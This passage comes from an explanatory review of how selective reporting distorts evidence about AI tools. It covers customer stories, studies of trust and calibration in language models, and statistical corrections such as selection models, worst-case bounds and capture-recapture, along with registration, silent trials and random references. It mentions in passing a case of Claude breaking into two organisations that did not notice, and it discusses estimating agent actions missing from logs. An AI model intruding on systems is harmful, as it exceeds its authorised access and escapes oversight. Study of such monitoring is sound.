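None of these experiments was about AI. The participants faced unfamiliar puzzles for small rewards, whereas a hospital buying software can call other customers, run its own pilot and consult specialists. Buyers also know that vendors want to make a sale. These advantages should reduce the error, but expertise may not be enough. Barron and colleagues cite a 2009 study by Koehler and Mercer of investment companies that advertise only their best-performing funds. In that study, both experts and novices failed to allow for the selection.

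In other ways, buyers are worse off than the participants. Enke explained exactly how the data arose, as did Barron and colleagues, and Lifchits and colleagues made people acknowledge the bias. A vendor's website does neither, and it adds quotations and explanations that make its examples more persuasive. The experiments are therefore good evidence that AI success stories shift beliefs in the direction the stories favour, but weak evidence about how far, so they don't justify expecting a 55-point shift among hospital managers.

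The same habit can make people too pessimistic. The two groups in the unicorn experiment moved in opposite directions because they saw opposite examples. Someone who learns about AI mainly from incident databases and news of failures also sees a filtered sample, and may underestimate a system that works well.

### What people believe about AI's accuracy

Some studies find that people are too optimistic about AI, but the research as a whole doesn't show one general overestimate. The developers in METR's first experiment thought AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down. *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026) found that people overestimate AI's benefits on simple tasks and use it more than they expect to. Almost nobody said they would use AI to think of another word for "enjoy", but 54% did when given the task. The gap between predicted and actual use was significant for eight of twelve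 easy tasks but only three of twelve difficult ones. In both studies, though, people were judging their own work, so published success stories may have had little to do with their mistakes.

Other studies found too little trust. *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025) describes people wrongly dismissing an AI's high-confidence accusations. This may reflect reluctance to accuse someone on a machine's word rather than a low opinion of AI in general. Participants' opinions of AI did vary modestly with its performance. Those in the low-accuracy condition were about 0.3 standard deviations more inclined than those in the high-accuracy condition to think that AI does worse than an average person.

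People can also lose confidence in a program after seeing it make a mistake. Psychologists call it algorithm aversion when people then abandon the program even though it does better than the alternative. In interviews for *Bias, Accuracy, and Trust* (2025), some users said they had expected ChatGPT to be highly accurate and became cautious after noticing errors. Most thought they could generally tell when it was wrong, especially on subjects they knew. This caution is useful, but people are most likely to develop it on familiar subjects, where they need the least help. For example, a doctor will notice a wrong dose in a draft letter but may miss an error in the same program's legal advice.

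Whether a user should distrust a tool after an error depends on how many correct answers it also gave. Suppose she thinks the tool is equally likely to be 95% or 80% accurate. If its first answer is wrong, she should lower the chance that it is 95% accurate from 50% to 20%. But if it makes one error in twenty answers, she should raise that chance to 87%, because a tool that is 80% accurate would usually make more errors. If she remembers the error but forgets the nineteen correct answers, and doesn't account for this selection in her memory, she will trust the tool too little.

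Reports of failures also keep circulating after developers have replaced the systems that failed. METR's finding of a slowdown comes from early-2025 tools, and in its November 2026 pilot people worked much faster with a newer model than with an older one. If a type of AI tool halves its error rate every year, a reader who judges it by an accurate three-year-old test will expect eight times as many errors as it now makes. Old success stories also describe weaker systems than those on sale today. The age of the evidence can therefore make a reader too pessimistic about AI while the selection of stories makes her too optimistic, and she cannot assume that the two errors cancel out.

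### Whether language models inherit the optimism

Readers can also ask a language model to weigh the evidence, but the model may have learned from the same filtered literature. *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* proposes that models trained mostly on positive results will overestimate how often experiments succeed. The paper reports no experiment but outlines one in which researchers would give models the starting details of 200 to 500 completed clinical trials, hide the results and ask for the probability of success. It predicts that models will give high probabilities to trials that failed. A better test of optimism is whether the average forecast exceeds the share of trials that succeeded, because even a perfectly calibrated forecaster gives some failed trials a high probability.

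Chauhan (2026) argues in *Dead Science Walking* that the problem gets worse when AI systems carry out research. A search finds mostly positive papers, a language model turns them into a confident summary, and an automated reviewer rates confident claims higher. Chauhan supposes that these stages multiply the bias by 1.4, 1.3 and 1.2, or about 2.2 in total. These factors are rough estimates based on related research, not measurements of a working system, so they only illustrate how moderate biases could compound.

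The closest experimental evidence shows slight pessimism on average, rather than optimism. Fezzi (2026), in *Leakage, Recall and the Limits of Temporal Holdouts*, asked four models for the probability that each of 675 late-stage cancer trials had run to completion. The models' average forecasts were between 66% and 71%, while 75% of the trials had been completed.

However, a completed trial doesn't necessarily have a good result, and only about 16% of the stopped trials in Fezzi's wider dataset ended because the treatment wasn't working or seemed unlikely to. The models also had information that wasn't available before the trials began. The registry's enrolment figure for a stopped trial counts only the patients who joined before it stopped, so a low number is a clue to the outcome. And when Fezzi removed the titles and registration numbers, the models could still supply the exact registration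 number for 43% to 69% of the trials. The test proposed in *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* will have the same problem if it is run on old trials, because a model can recall a result instead of forecasting it.

In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026) gave models results from related experiments and asked for the probability that a biological hypothesis was true, for instance that a drug makes a gene less active in certain cancer cells. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol gave probabilities that were too low on average. Within the margin of error, their forecasts scored no better than answering 50% every time.

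This is also an imperfect test of inherited optimism, because the researchers chose the hypotheses so that exactly half were true. If most such hypotheses are false outside the test, a model whose estimates reflected this would give low probabilities and appear too pessimistic. Telling the models to start from 50% improved their calibration modestly, which fits that explanation. The models also changed their estimates too much after each new result. If they do the same with customer stories, a few favourable ones could shift their estimates too far, even if those estimates were unbiased at the start.

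There is some evidence of optimism elsewhere. *Can AI Debias the News?* (2026) found that language models' edits made news articles more acceptable to readers from the other political side, but that the models overestimated how well their edits worked. The overestimate could have many causes besides a shortage of published failures. Together, these studies leave the proposal unproven and make it unlikely that models are optimistic about everything.

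A chatbot can give a buyer biased advice even if it inherited no bias from its training. If the hospital manager asks one to search the web for evidence on the letter-drafting software, it will probably find the same twenty customer stories that she did. Even a well-calibrated chatbot would need the number of hospitals that had tried the software, which is no easier for it to find than for her.

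## Statistical methods for detecting and correcting the bias

Statisticians can sometimes estimate what a filtered record leaves out, depending on what else they know. They can measure the bias directly if they have a complete list of attempts and results. If they have only the published studies, they can look for signs of selection, provided that each study reports an effect and its margin of error. Customer stories rarely report both, so the remaining methods can usually give only a wide range of possible success rates.

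### Comparing publications with a complete record

The clearest measurement of publication bias comes from antidepressant trials. Drug companies must register with the FDA the trials they intend to use for approval, and the FDA keeps the results whether or not a journal publishes them. *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (2008), by Erick Turner's group, compared the FDA's files on 74 trials of 12 drugs with the journal articles about those trials.

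| | Positive, according to the FDA | Negative or questionable |
|---|---|---|
| All trials | 38 | 36 |
| Journal article gave a positive result | 37 | 11 |
| Journal article gave a negative result | 0 | 3 |
| No journal article | 1 | 22 |

In the journals, 48 of 51 trials (94%) seemed positive. The share of positive trials was 51% in the FDA's files. The drugs' average effect also looked 32% larger in the journals than in the files.

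Missing trials explain only about half of the gap. Positive trials were about 2.5 times as likely as the others to be published (97% against 39%), which alone would have raised the positive share from 51% to 73%. The rest of the rise came from 11 articles that presented a disappointing trial as a success. *The cumulative effect of reporting and citation biases on the apparent efficacy*, which covers a larger set of 105 trials, reports that authors did this by omitting unfavourable outcomes or swapping the main outcome with a secondary one. A method that detects only missing studies would not catch these changes.

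Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022) repeated the comparison for four antidepressants approved between 2008 and 2013. Journals accurately reported 47% of the negative trials, up from 11% for the older drugs, and exaggerated the average effect by about half as much. But for one drug, vilazodone, journals published both positive trials and none of the five negative ones, much as a vendor might publish only its successful case studies on its website.

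Most AI deployments have no equivalent of the FDA's files. Even the registry count of clinical AI studies with undisclosed results shows only how many results are missing, not whether they were good or bad.

### Funnel plots and Egger's regression

When there is no complete record of studies, researchers can compare large published studies with small ones, using each study's effect size and standard error. The effect size is often the difference between two groups' averages, measured in standard deviations so that studies with different scales can be plotted on the same graph. The standard error measures how far chance typically moves the estimate from the true value, and it is larger in smaller studies.

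A funnel plot shows each study as a dot, with its effect size on the horizontal axis and its standard error on the vertical axis, and the most precise studies at the top. If nothing is missing, the large studies cluster near the true effect and the small ones scatter evenly on both sides, so the dots form an upside-down funnel. If small studies with poor results are missing, one lower corner of the funnel is empty.

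Suppose an AI tool has no effect on people's work, and journals print only statistically significant improvements, meaning estimates at least 1.96 standard errors above zero. A large study with a standard error of 0.1 needs an estimate of at least about 0.2 to be published, while a small study with a standard error of 0.3 needs at least about 0.6. The average published effect will be 0.23 among the large studies and 0.70 among the small ones, although the true effect is zero.

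Egger's regression tests for this pattern by fitting a straight line through the dots:

effect size = a + b × standard error

If b differs from zero by more than chance would explain, the plot is lopsided. The predicted effect for a study with no random error is a. In the example, a is the correct answer, since the line reaches zero at a standard error of zero. But Andrews and Kasy show that a can be wrong, because the relationship is generally curved under selection. They accept the regression as a test for selection but warn that it cannot detect some forms of it.

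The test also assumes that true effects are unrelated to study size. This assumption fails if, for example, small studies use easy tasks in laboratories and large ones use hard tasks in companies. The small studies would then show larger effects even if every result were published.

Funnel plots can also miss bias that exists. *Adjustment for reporting bias in network meta-analysis of antidepressant trials* drew funnel plots of the published trials in the 2008 comparison and found no sign that small trials had larger effects for any of the 12 drugs, although the FDA's files show that the published record was biased. There were only about four published trials per drug, too few for a convincing funnel.

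### Selection models

A selection model estimates the filter itself. Let x be a study's estimate, σ its standard error and z = x/σ. Let f(x) be the probability density of getting the estimate x in a study of that size, before any filtering, and let w(z) be the relative chance that a result with that z reaches print. The likelihood of a published estimate xᵢ is then:

Lᵢ = w(xᵢ/σᵢ) f(xᵢ) / ∫ w(x/σᵢ) f(x) dx

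The numerator weights each possible result by its chance of publication. The denominator is the overall chance of publication for a study of that size, and dividing by it makes the probabilities of all publishable results add up to one. In the usual version, f is a normal curve with mean μ and variance τ² + σᵢ², where μ is the average true effect and τ is the standard deviation of true effects across studies. Statisticians multiply together the Lᵢ for all the studies and find the values of μ, τ and w that make the product largest.

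Doubling w everywhere does not change the likelihood, because the factor cancels. The model can therefore estimate relative publication probabilities, but not the share of all studies that were published.

In one example from Andrews and Kasy, a journal prints every significant result and a tenth of the others. If the true effect is always zero, 5% of studies will be significant by chance. The journal will print all of those and a tenth of the remaining 95%, which is 9.5% of all studies. So 34% of the published studies (5 out of 14.5) will report a significant effect that doesn't exist.

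Older selection models assume a particular shape for the distribution of true effects. Andrews and Kasy proved that, in principle, analysts can recover both that distribution and the filter from the published studies without such an assumption. Before filtering, small studies' results should look like large studies' results with extra noise, so any other difference reveals the filter. The method requires studies of many different sizes. It also assumes that true effects are unrelated to study size, as Egger's regression does, and that the chance of publication depends only on z. Once analysts know the filter, they can correct each study's estimate as well as the average.

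Andrews and Kasy also developed a method that uses replications. Imagine that researchers repeat 100 published pilots of AI tools under the original conditions and report every result. In 20 cases the original pilot succeeded and the repeat failed, while in 2 the original failed and the repeat succeeded. Without selection, the two kinds of reversal should be equally common, because chance determines which attempt came first. The ratio of 20 to 2 suggests that successes were ten times as likely to be published as failures. When Andrews and Kasy applied the method to replications in psychology and experimental economics, they estimated that significant results were over 30 times as likely to be published as insignificant ones. Their other method gave similar answers using only the original studies, which is good evidence that the other method can work. However, the vendor of an AI tool may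 update the model before anyone can repeat the pilot.

Selection models can also fail badly. *Beyond Publication-Bias Detection* (Schimmack, 2026) simulated literatures under 5,184 sets of conditions and counted how often six tests detected the bias. None of the tests averaged the conventional 80% detection rate. With 1,000 studies, a standard selection model detected bias 95% of the time when the simulation matched the model's assumptions, but only 7% of the time when the publication filter was gradual and 60% of the significant results were false positives.

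In one of Schimmack's simulations, the true average effect was zero, the true effects were not normally distributed, and half of the insignificant results were missing. The unadjusted average was 0.13. The selection model estimated that insignificant results were more likely to be published than significant ones, and its corrected average was 0.17, further from the true value of zero than the unadjusted average.

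A test that finds no bias is therefore only weak evidence that there is none. Schimmack recommends estimating how much bias the data allow and reporting the upper limit, which is good advice whatever the method. He prefers z-curve, which uses the pattern of significant results to estimate how many insignificant ones there should be. In his simulations, it gave more accurate margins of error than the selection model, though they were often wide. He helped to develop z-curve, so an independent repeat of the comparison would be useful.

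### Bias tests in studies of AI's effects

Several research teams have applied these tests to experiments on people working or learning with AI. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) used AI agents to find and combine 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers. *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (Maier, Gunzenhäuser and colleagues, 2026) combined 16 estimates of how AI affects programmers' productivity. Both used Egger's regression and trim-and-fill, which adds mirror images of the studies that make a funnel plot lopsided.

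| Comparison | Average effect, in standard deviations | Egger's regression | Studies added by trim-and-fill |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with AI against people alone (Vaccaro and colleagues) | +0.53 | Lopsided (p < 0.001) | None |
| People with AI against the better of the person or the AI alone (Vaccaro and colleagues) | −0.35 | Not clearly lopsided (p = 0.098) | None |
| Programmers with AI against programmers without it (Maier and colleagues) | +0.33 | Lopsided (p < 0.001) | None |

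Maier and colleagues suggest that the funnel plot is asymmetric because AI's effects differ between studies, not because results are missing. The effects do differ, averaging 0.73 in laboratory experiments, 0.19 in companies and 0.01 in open-source projects, and the setting explained about 36% of the variation. But Maier and colleagues also treat the fact that trim-and-fill added no studies as evidence that nobody suppressed null results. That evidence is weak, because the method can easily miss suppression when effects vary this much. A disappointing laboratory experiment may also be easier to abandon than a large study inside a company. Fourteen studies are too few to separate these explanations.

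Vaccaro and colleagues caution that trim-and-fill cannot fully resolve their concern about small studies. They also excluded preprints and unpublished work, so their sample contains only studies that journals had accepted. The 0.53 is therefore more likely to be too high than too low. The negative result in the second row, −0.35, is harder to attribute to publication bias. If researchers prefer to publish experiments in which people and AI do better together than either does alone, the true average is even lower.

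*LLAMA LIMA* (2026) pools experiments on generative AI and learning mathematics, and averages the results of several selection models and regression methods. The estimated probability of publication bias fell from about 50% to 27%, which the paper rightly calls only "anecdotal evidence" against bias. After adjustment, the average effect was 0.50, with a 95% interval from 0.00 to 0.72, which ranges from no benefit to a large one.

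### Scores just above round numbers

Selection models usually assume that researchers report what they found, even if journals print only some of it. But researchers may also p-hack, adjusting their results until they qualify for publication. Cai, Pernoud and Xu (2026), in *Does p-Hacking Mitigate or Exacerbate the Effects of Publication Bias?*, distinguish fast p-hacking from slow p-hacking. A team p-hacks fast if it reruns a whole pilot until it gets a good result, and slowly if it drops a few awkward data points or moves a cut-off. Slow p-hacking usually produces a result just past the threshold.

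In their model, fast p-hacking always makes published estimates more exaggerated. Slow p-hacking can reduce the exaggeration if journals are very selective, because it allows modest results to be published in place of lucky, extreme ones. Cai and colleagues estimate that p-hacking may have removed as much as 54% of the bias in research on behavioural nudges, while adding 27% to the bias in research on development aid. These findings do not justify p-hacking, because the estimates depend on strong assumptions and slow p-hacking also increases the number of false positives. But they mean that correcting only for missing studies can produce the wrong answer.

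Slow p-hacking leaves a visible trace when many researchers aim for the same target. *Evidence of questionable research practices in clinical prediction models* (White, Parsons and colleagues, 2023) looked for this trace in the AUROC, the measure used for Epic's sepsis model. Researchers often call a model "good" or "excellent" once its AUROC passes 0.7, 0.8 or 0.9, although these thresholds have no scientific basis. The study used a program to extract 306,888 AUROC values, including confidence interval limits, from the abstracts of medical papers. It then counted the main estimates in steps of 0.01 and compared the counts with a smooth curve.

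Clearly too many values fell just above each of the three thresholds, and too few just below. Model performance alone should not make 0.81 more common than 0.79, so some researchers must have reanalysed their data, or chosen among several models, until the score crossed a threshold. The pattern also appeared in *PLOS ONE*, a journal that welcomes negative results, which suggests that editors' preferences do not fully explain it.

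White and colleagues needed only a very large number of scores on one scale and a known threshold, not standard errors or a list of unpublished studies. But their method cannot identify which scores are inflated, or by how much. A hospital that reads about a model with an AUROC of 0.81 should be slightly more suspicious than if it were 0.84, but many models do score 0.81. The method also misses exaggeration that isn't aimed at a threshold, such as reporting 0.88 instead of 0.84. The result is not specific to AI, because the papers cover prediction models of every kind, including simple statistical ones.

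### Papers that leave out the cost

Another approach is to check whether authors omit a figure more often when it would embarrass them. *The AI-Enabled Scientific Frontier* (Manso, Fu and Thompson, 2026) collected published comparisons of AI with older methods of scientific analysis. Nearly all the papers gave numbers for performance, but fewer than half of the comparisons gave numbers for computing cost. In the 1,122 comparisons where AI replaced an older method, the study found no link between better AI performance and whether authors gave a numerical cost (p = 0.814).

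This is mildly reassuring, but the test had two weaknesses. The dataset excluded papers that gave no indication of cost, not even a verbal one. The test also compared cost reporting with performance, whereas the main worry is that authors omit the cost when it is high.

Other figures in the supplement allow a rough check of that worry. AI usually needs less computation than the simulations it replaces but more than the statistical methods it replaces. Numerical figures for computation were available for 46% of the comparisons with simulations (137 of 297) and 36% of those with statistical methods (298 of 825). Researchers were therefore somewhat more likely to publish these figures where AI tends to compare well. This could have an innocent explanation, since speed is often the reason for replacing a simulation and researchers would naturally measure it. Many comparisons also come from the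 same papers, so the difference is less certain than it would be if they were independent, but it is enough to leave the question open.

### Why customer stories defeat these methods

The hospital manager cannot draw a funnel plot of her twenty customer stories because their results have no common measure. One story might report that the software saved 5,000 hours, another that replies went out 40% faster, and a third that the nurses love it. Most stories also lack a standard error, and she cannot calculate one without knowing how many letters each hospital counted or how much the savings varied. A story that reports 92 correct letters out of 100 would be an exception, because those two numbers give a standard error of about 2.7 percentage points.

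Even twenty such exceptions would not be enough for a selection model if the vendor published only successes. The model would have to estimate the number of failures from the pattern among the successes alone, using assumptions that nobody could check. She also has no list of attempts to compare the stories with. Looking for scores bunched above a threshold requires thousands of results, and vendors have no common target.

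### Worst-case bounds

An analyst who can find out how many hospitals tried the software can calculate the best and worst possible success rates by filling in the missing results with every possible value. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (Srivastava and Sah, 2026) recommends methods of this kind, associated with the economist Charles Manski, for analysing incident databases.

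Suppose there were 1,000 deployments, of which 200 have published results, and 180 of those succeeded. If all 800 unreported deployments failed, the true success rate is 180/1,000, or 18%. If all 800 succeeded, it is 980/1,000, or 98%. The range is 80 percentage points wide because 80% of the results are missing, and a larger sample with the same share missing would have an equally wide range. About 21% of the older clinical AI studies had disclosed results, so the equivalent range for them would be about 79 points wide.

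An assumption can narrow the range, and the calculation makes clear how much work the assumption is doing.

| Assumption about the 1,000 deployments | Possible success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 18% to 98% |
| Unreported deployments did no better than reported ones | 18% to 90% |
| Successes were 2 to 10 times as likely as failures to be reported | 47% to 82% |

The second row caps the success rate of unreported deployments at 90%, the rate among reported ones. This is a mild assumption for customer stories, since vendors have little reason to hide successes. It would be less safe if many satisfied customers refused to be named, for example because they saw the software as a competitive advantage.

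The third row uses the formula for published odds, which here are 180/20, or 9. The true odds are therefore 4.5 if successes were twice as likely as failures to be reported, and 0.9 if they were ten times as likely. The lower ratio is close to the one found in the FDA's files on antidepressants. There is no comparable measurement for AI deployments, and a ratio of ten may be too low for marketing material, so this narrower range is only as reliable as the guessed ratios.

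Assuming the manager's twenty stories are all true, the software's success rate is between 91% and 100% if 22 hospitals tried it, and between 5% and 100% if 400 did.

The bounds account for missing results but not for misreported ones. If 18 of the 180 reported successes were really failures, the lower bound would fall from 18% to about 16%. The drop would be much larger in a set of deployments where most results were public and authors had relabelled failures as often as they did in the antidepressant trials.

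### Estimating unseen incidents from two lists

The total number of failures is often unknown, but capture-recapture can help estimate it. Biologists use this method to count fish in a lake. They catch some, mark and release them, then catch a second batch and see how many are marked. For failures, two incident lists can take the place of the two catches.

Suppose one list has 120 incidents, another has 80, and 24 appear on both. The second list contains 24 of the first list's 120 incidents, or 20%. If it also caught 20% of all incidents, its 80 entries imply a total of 400. The general formula is:

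estimated total = (entries on list A × entries on list B) / entries on both

The two lists together contain 176 different incidents, so about 224 would be on neither.

The formula assumes that being on one list doesn't make an incident more likely to be on the other. News coverage breaks this assumption because it brings dramatic failures to the attention of both lists' editors. Suppose there are 40 prominent incidents and 600 obscure ones. List A catches 75% of the prominent ones and 15% of the obscure ones, and list B catches 50% and 10%. If the lists are otherwise independent, they will have 120 and 80 entries and share 24, as before, so the formula will again estimate 400 incidents when there are actually 640.

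Real incident databases would have this problem. According to *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026), the AI Incident Database had 1,460 incidents and the OECD's incident monitor had 9,218. The two probably draw on many of the same news sources, which lowers the estimate. They also define incidents slightly differently, and both sometimes combine related events into one entry. This makes it hard to tell which entries match, and missed matches raise the estimate. If the two lists in the example shared 30 incidents but only 24 were matched, the estimate would be 400 instead of 320.

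The overlap between news-based lists cannot reveal incidents that had no chance of reaching the news, such as Claude's break-ins at the two organisations that had not noticed them. A third list lets statisticians model some of the dependence between the other two, but it doesn't help with incidents that no list could catch.

Capture-recapture is more promising inside an organisation, where someone can arrange for the checks to be independent. Two nurses could separately review the same 1,000 letters drafted by the hospital's software. If one finds 30 errors, the other finds 20, and 12 errors are on both lists, the estimated total is 50. Together they found 38, so they missed about 12. The estimate is probably too low, because both nurses tend to notice the obvious errors and miss the subtle ones, but it is much better than assuming they found everything.

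*Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (2026) proposes a similar use for AI agents, whose actions may be missing from some of the logs meant to record them. The paper sets out six conditions for comparing incomplete logs in this way. Its data is all synthetic, so the method still needs to be tested on real systems, where one fault can stop several logs from recording the same action.

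## Reporting practices that would reduce the bias

Statistical corrections mostly fail on customer stories because nobody recorded how many organisations tried the product or what they meant to measure. Before a deployment starts, an organisation can record in an hour that it is trying the product and what it plans to measure. A year later this may be impossible, because people have changed jobs and everyone knows which projects worked.

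### Registering deployments before launch

To register a deployment, an organisation would post a short public entry that nobody could delete, before anyone used the system for real work. The entry would name the system, the start date, the one measure that will count as the main result, and the date when the result is due. Readers could then count the deployments that never reported, and check whether the organisation had published the measure it first chose. Existing government registers of AI tools don't go this far. Even with a register, early adopters would not be typical, so their results could still be better than other organisations should expect.

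In 2021, *Role of Artificial Intelligence Applications in Real-Life Clinical Practice* noted that more than 20 health care institutions had adopted IDx-DR, an FDA-approved system that examines photographs of the eye for damage from diabetes, but a literature search found only one related published result. A register of deployments would have included those that led to no publication.

The best evidence that registration changes what people publish comes from medicine. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) covers 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease, all funded by America's National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, none of which had been registered before publication, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on the main outcome. Of the 25 published later, all of which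 had been registered before publication, 2 (8%) did.

Registration could produce such a fall by stopping researchers from choosing their main outcome after seeing the data. Twelve of the later trials found a significant benefit on some other cardiovascular measure. If their authors had been free to promote that measure, between 48% and 56% of the later trials could have reported a success, almost the same share as before 2000. (The range depends on whether the two trials with a positive main result are among the twelve.)

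Kaplan and Irvin considered several other explanations. The later trials were no more likely to test a treatment against an effective rival instead of a placebo. Drug companies had contributed to nearly all of them, which should have made favourable results more common. But ordinary heart care had improved, leaving less for a new treatment to add, and the institute had become directly involved in running most of its trials. Kaplan and Irvin say their data cannot establish the cause. Every later trial was registered and no earlier one was, so the comparison can't separate the effect of registration from that of anything else that changed around 2000.

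According to the start dates they list, 18 of the 25 later trials had received funding before the registry opened in 2000. Registration came too late to affect how researchers designed those 18, although it could still have discouraged them from switching outcomes at the end. Very large trials in general also tend not to find a significant benefit. *Agreement Between Mega-Trials and Smaller Trials* (2024) found that 33 of 120 very large trials (28%) significantly favoured the treatment, a share between Kaplan and Irvin's two figures. Registration probably explains part of the fall, but we can't tell from these trials how much.

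### A register needs someone to chase the results

*An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel and colleagues, 2021) offers a more direct comparison, from psychology. It took the first hypothesis from each of 152 randomly chosen ordinary papers and 71 Registered Reports, and found the gap mentioned earlier, with positive results in 96% of the ordinary papers and 44% of the Registered Reports. But researchers choose which format to use, and those who doubt a hypothesis or want to repeat an experiment that looks shaky have more reason to want the guaranteed publication that a Registered Report offers. *Comparative Analysis of Registered Reports and the Standard Research Literature* (O'Mahony, 2023) matched each of 170 Registered Reports with two ordinary papers and still found fewer supported hypotheses in the Registered Reports, so differences in subject matter probably don't explain the whole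 gap.

Registration without guaranteed publication seems to do much less. *Preregistration in practice* (van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues, 2023), which excluded Registered Reports, compared 193 preregistered studies with 193 similar studies that were not preregistered. The preregistered studies did not have a lower share of positive results. However, all 193 preregistered studies had been published and had earned either a preregistration badge or a prize for publishing a preregistered study, so the sample omitted any that researchers had abandoned in disappointment.

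This finding is the most useful of the three for AI deployments. A register does little if organisations can quietly fail to report their results, so whoever runs it has to chase overdue results and mark the missing ones. Buyers can help by treating an overdue entry as weak evidence that the deployment went badly.

Registration appears to do little harm to research quality. The registered studies had larger samples and took no longer to publish. *Questionable Research Practices, Low Statistical Power, and Other Obstacles to Replicability* describes a study in which 353 researchers judged Registered Reports more rigorous than ordinary papers and no less creative.

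### Publishing what was stopped

When an organisation abandons a deployment, it should also add the date, the reason and the last results it measured to the register entry. This takes half an hour and causes some embarrassment, but it keeps failed projects visible. Kaplan and Irvin used grant records in a similar way to look for the main papers from 84 trials, and found that 10 had none.

If teams chose their reason for ending a deployment from a fixed list, such as the six groups that Chappidi and Singh used, readers could tell a tool that made too many mistakes from one whose budget ran out. Teams will be tempted to pick the most flattering reason, so the tool's last results matter too. British ministers called several AI pilots successful while closing them, and other departments would have learned much more from an accuracy figure.

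### Lotteries and staged rollouts

A department with more volunteers than licences can allocate the licences by lottery. Volunteers who don't get a licence are as keen as those who do, so they make a fair comparison group. At the Department for Work and Pensions, a lottery among the people who wanted Copilot would have made the doubtful adjustment for enthusiasm largely unnecessary.

If everyone will eventually get the tool, an organisation can randomise the order instead. Suppose a hospital has twelve departments and switches on the letter-drafting software in three more each month, in an order drawn by lot. In the second month it can compare six departments that have the software with six that don't, during the same flu season and staff shortages. Nobody has to give up the tool permanently, so fewer people should refuse to take part than in METR's second experiment.

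Some staff with licences will never open the software, and the hospital has to count them too, because dropping them would reintroduce the selection bias. The main drawback is that the last departments wait three months for software that may work well, though the delay spares them three months of errors if it works badly. Random allocation inside one organisation also can't make that organisation typical of others. Opower's first ten sites ran randomised trials, and their results still overstated what later sites would achieve.

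### Silent trials

In a silent trial, a system runs on real cases as they arrive, but its output stays hidden from the people making decisions. This tests the system on local data before it can do harm. Hiding the output also prevents it from influencing the records researchers later use to judge the system. Such influence was a concern in the favourable study of Epic's second sepsis model.

*The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes a model that checks ultrasound images of infants' kidneys for blockages that will need surgery. Its AUROC was 0.90 on images held back from its training data, but 0.50, no better than chance, on new patients at the same hospital between August and December 2020. At the chosen threshold, the model flagged every kidney.

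The new patients were younger on average, but adjusting for age and for which kidney was blocked barely helped. The main cause was that the developers had trained the model on JPEG images, while the new ones were PNG files. Saving the new images as JPEGs before analysis raised the AUROC to about 0.85, and a retrained model reached about 0.91 on a second group of new patients. Without this testing, a hospital would have discovered the problem only after using the model in patient care.

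This is a single case, reported after a good outcome, but performance often falls on new patients. *Real-World Implementation and Evaluation of AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support in Emergency Medicine* (2026) found that performance fell below earlier benchmarks when researchers tested systems at several sites, although patients still benefited. The University of Melbourne's *Deployed worldwide. Validated nowhere* states that a silent trial would have caught the failures of Epic's first sepsis model. This is plausible, because the Michigan researchers found those failures by comparing the model's scores with records. However, the article is also an advertisement, since the university sells help with designing silent trials.

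Silent trials cost little compared with randomised ones. A British hospital trust could approve its silent trial of a chest X-ray tool as a routine service evaluation, according to *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* (2026). *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* (2026) explains that American hospitals typically need an ethics review and a ruling on whether the software is a medical device. Silent trials also raise an ethical problem, because staff can't see the model's output even if it correctly flags a patient they have missed. And a silent trial can't show whether staff would act on the output, which was the problem with the Danish software for emergency calls.

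*Artificial Intelligence Models for Mortality and Outcome Prediction* (2026) found that only three of 75 studies of AI models for sepsis in intensive care reported testing a model on patients as they arrived. In *Artificial Intelligence, in context*, McCradden, London and colleagues (2025) call silent trials under-used and announce a consortium to write guidance for them. The guidance should include registration, because a vendor can withhold poor results from a silent trial more easily than from a public one.

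### Outside tests and random references

An outside evaluator can stop a vendor from choosing the test, the metric and the results to publish, but only if the contract forbids this before testing begins. Evolv's testers worked at a university, and the company still edited their report. The evaluator should pick the test cases, disclose who paid, and publish the results whatever they are. The vendor should be allowed to reply to the report but not to cut or withdraw it. Many vendors would refuse these terms, so large buyers would have to insist on them. If buyers pooled their money, the evaluator could also test randomly chosen products on the market.

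Vendors usually offer prospective buyers a few customers to call, and these are the same happy customers who appear in the case studies. A hospital manager can instead ask for a list of every hospital that has ever signed a contract, including those that left, and call five at random. If 40% of the hospitals were dissatisfied, five random calls would reach only satisfied ones about 8% of the time, while five calls to references picked by the vendor would do so almost every time.

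Even if ten random calls produce no complaints, up to 26% of customers could still be dissatisfied, so the calls are better for detecting a bad product than for confirming a good one. The manager should also count the hospitals that don't call back, and avoid replacing them with ones that are more willing to talk. The burden on customers would be small. If 100 buyers a year each called five of a vendor's 400 customers, each customer would get between one and two calls a year on average. The argument for random references rests on the logic of sampling, not on any trial of the practice. A vendor may refuse to share its customer list, but the manager learns something from the refusal.

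### What the reporting guidelines require

Medical researchers have written checklists for papers about AI. These checklists address omissions from published papers, but not papers that are never published.

| Guideline | Type of study | Examples of what authors should report |
|---|---|---|
| DECIDE-AI (2022) | Early, small-scale use in live care | How often staff used the system, its error rates and their causes, any changes made during the study, and when users overruled it |
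| CONSORT-AI (2020) | Randomised trials | The version, the handling of poor-quality inputs, how the researchers found and analysed errors, and access to the code |
| TRIPOD+AI (2024) | Development or testing of prediction models | The sample size and the reasons for it, the handling of missing data, and a full specification of the model |

TRIPOD+AI has 27 items and replaces a 2015 checklist written mainly for older statistical methods (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024, *TRIPOD+AI statement*).

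Compliance with CONSORT-AI is poor on the items that matter most for reliability. Ko, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Reporting Gaps and Challenges in Randomized Trials of Generative AI*, checked 74 reports of medical trials against the guideline. Only 23% fully reported the version of the AI, 36% fully reported an analysis of its errors, and none fully reported how the researchers dealt with poor-quality inputs. Only nine of the 74 mentioned the guideline.

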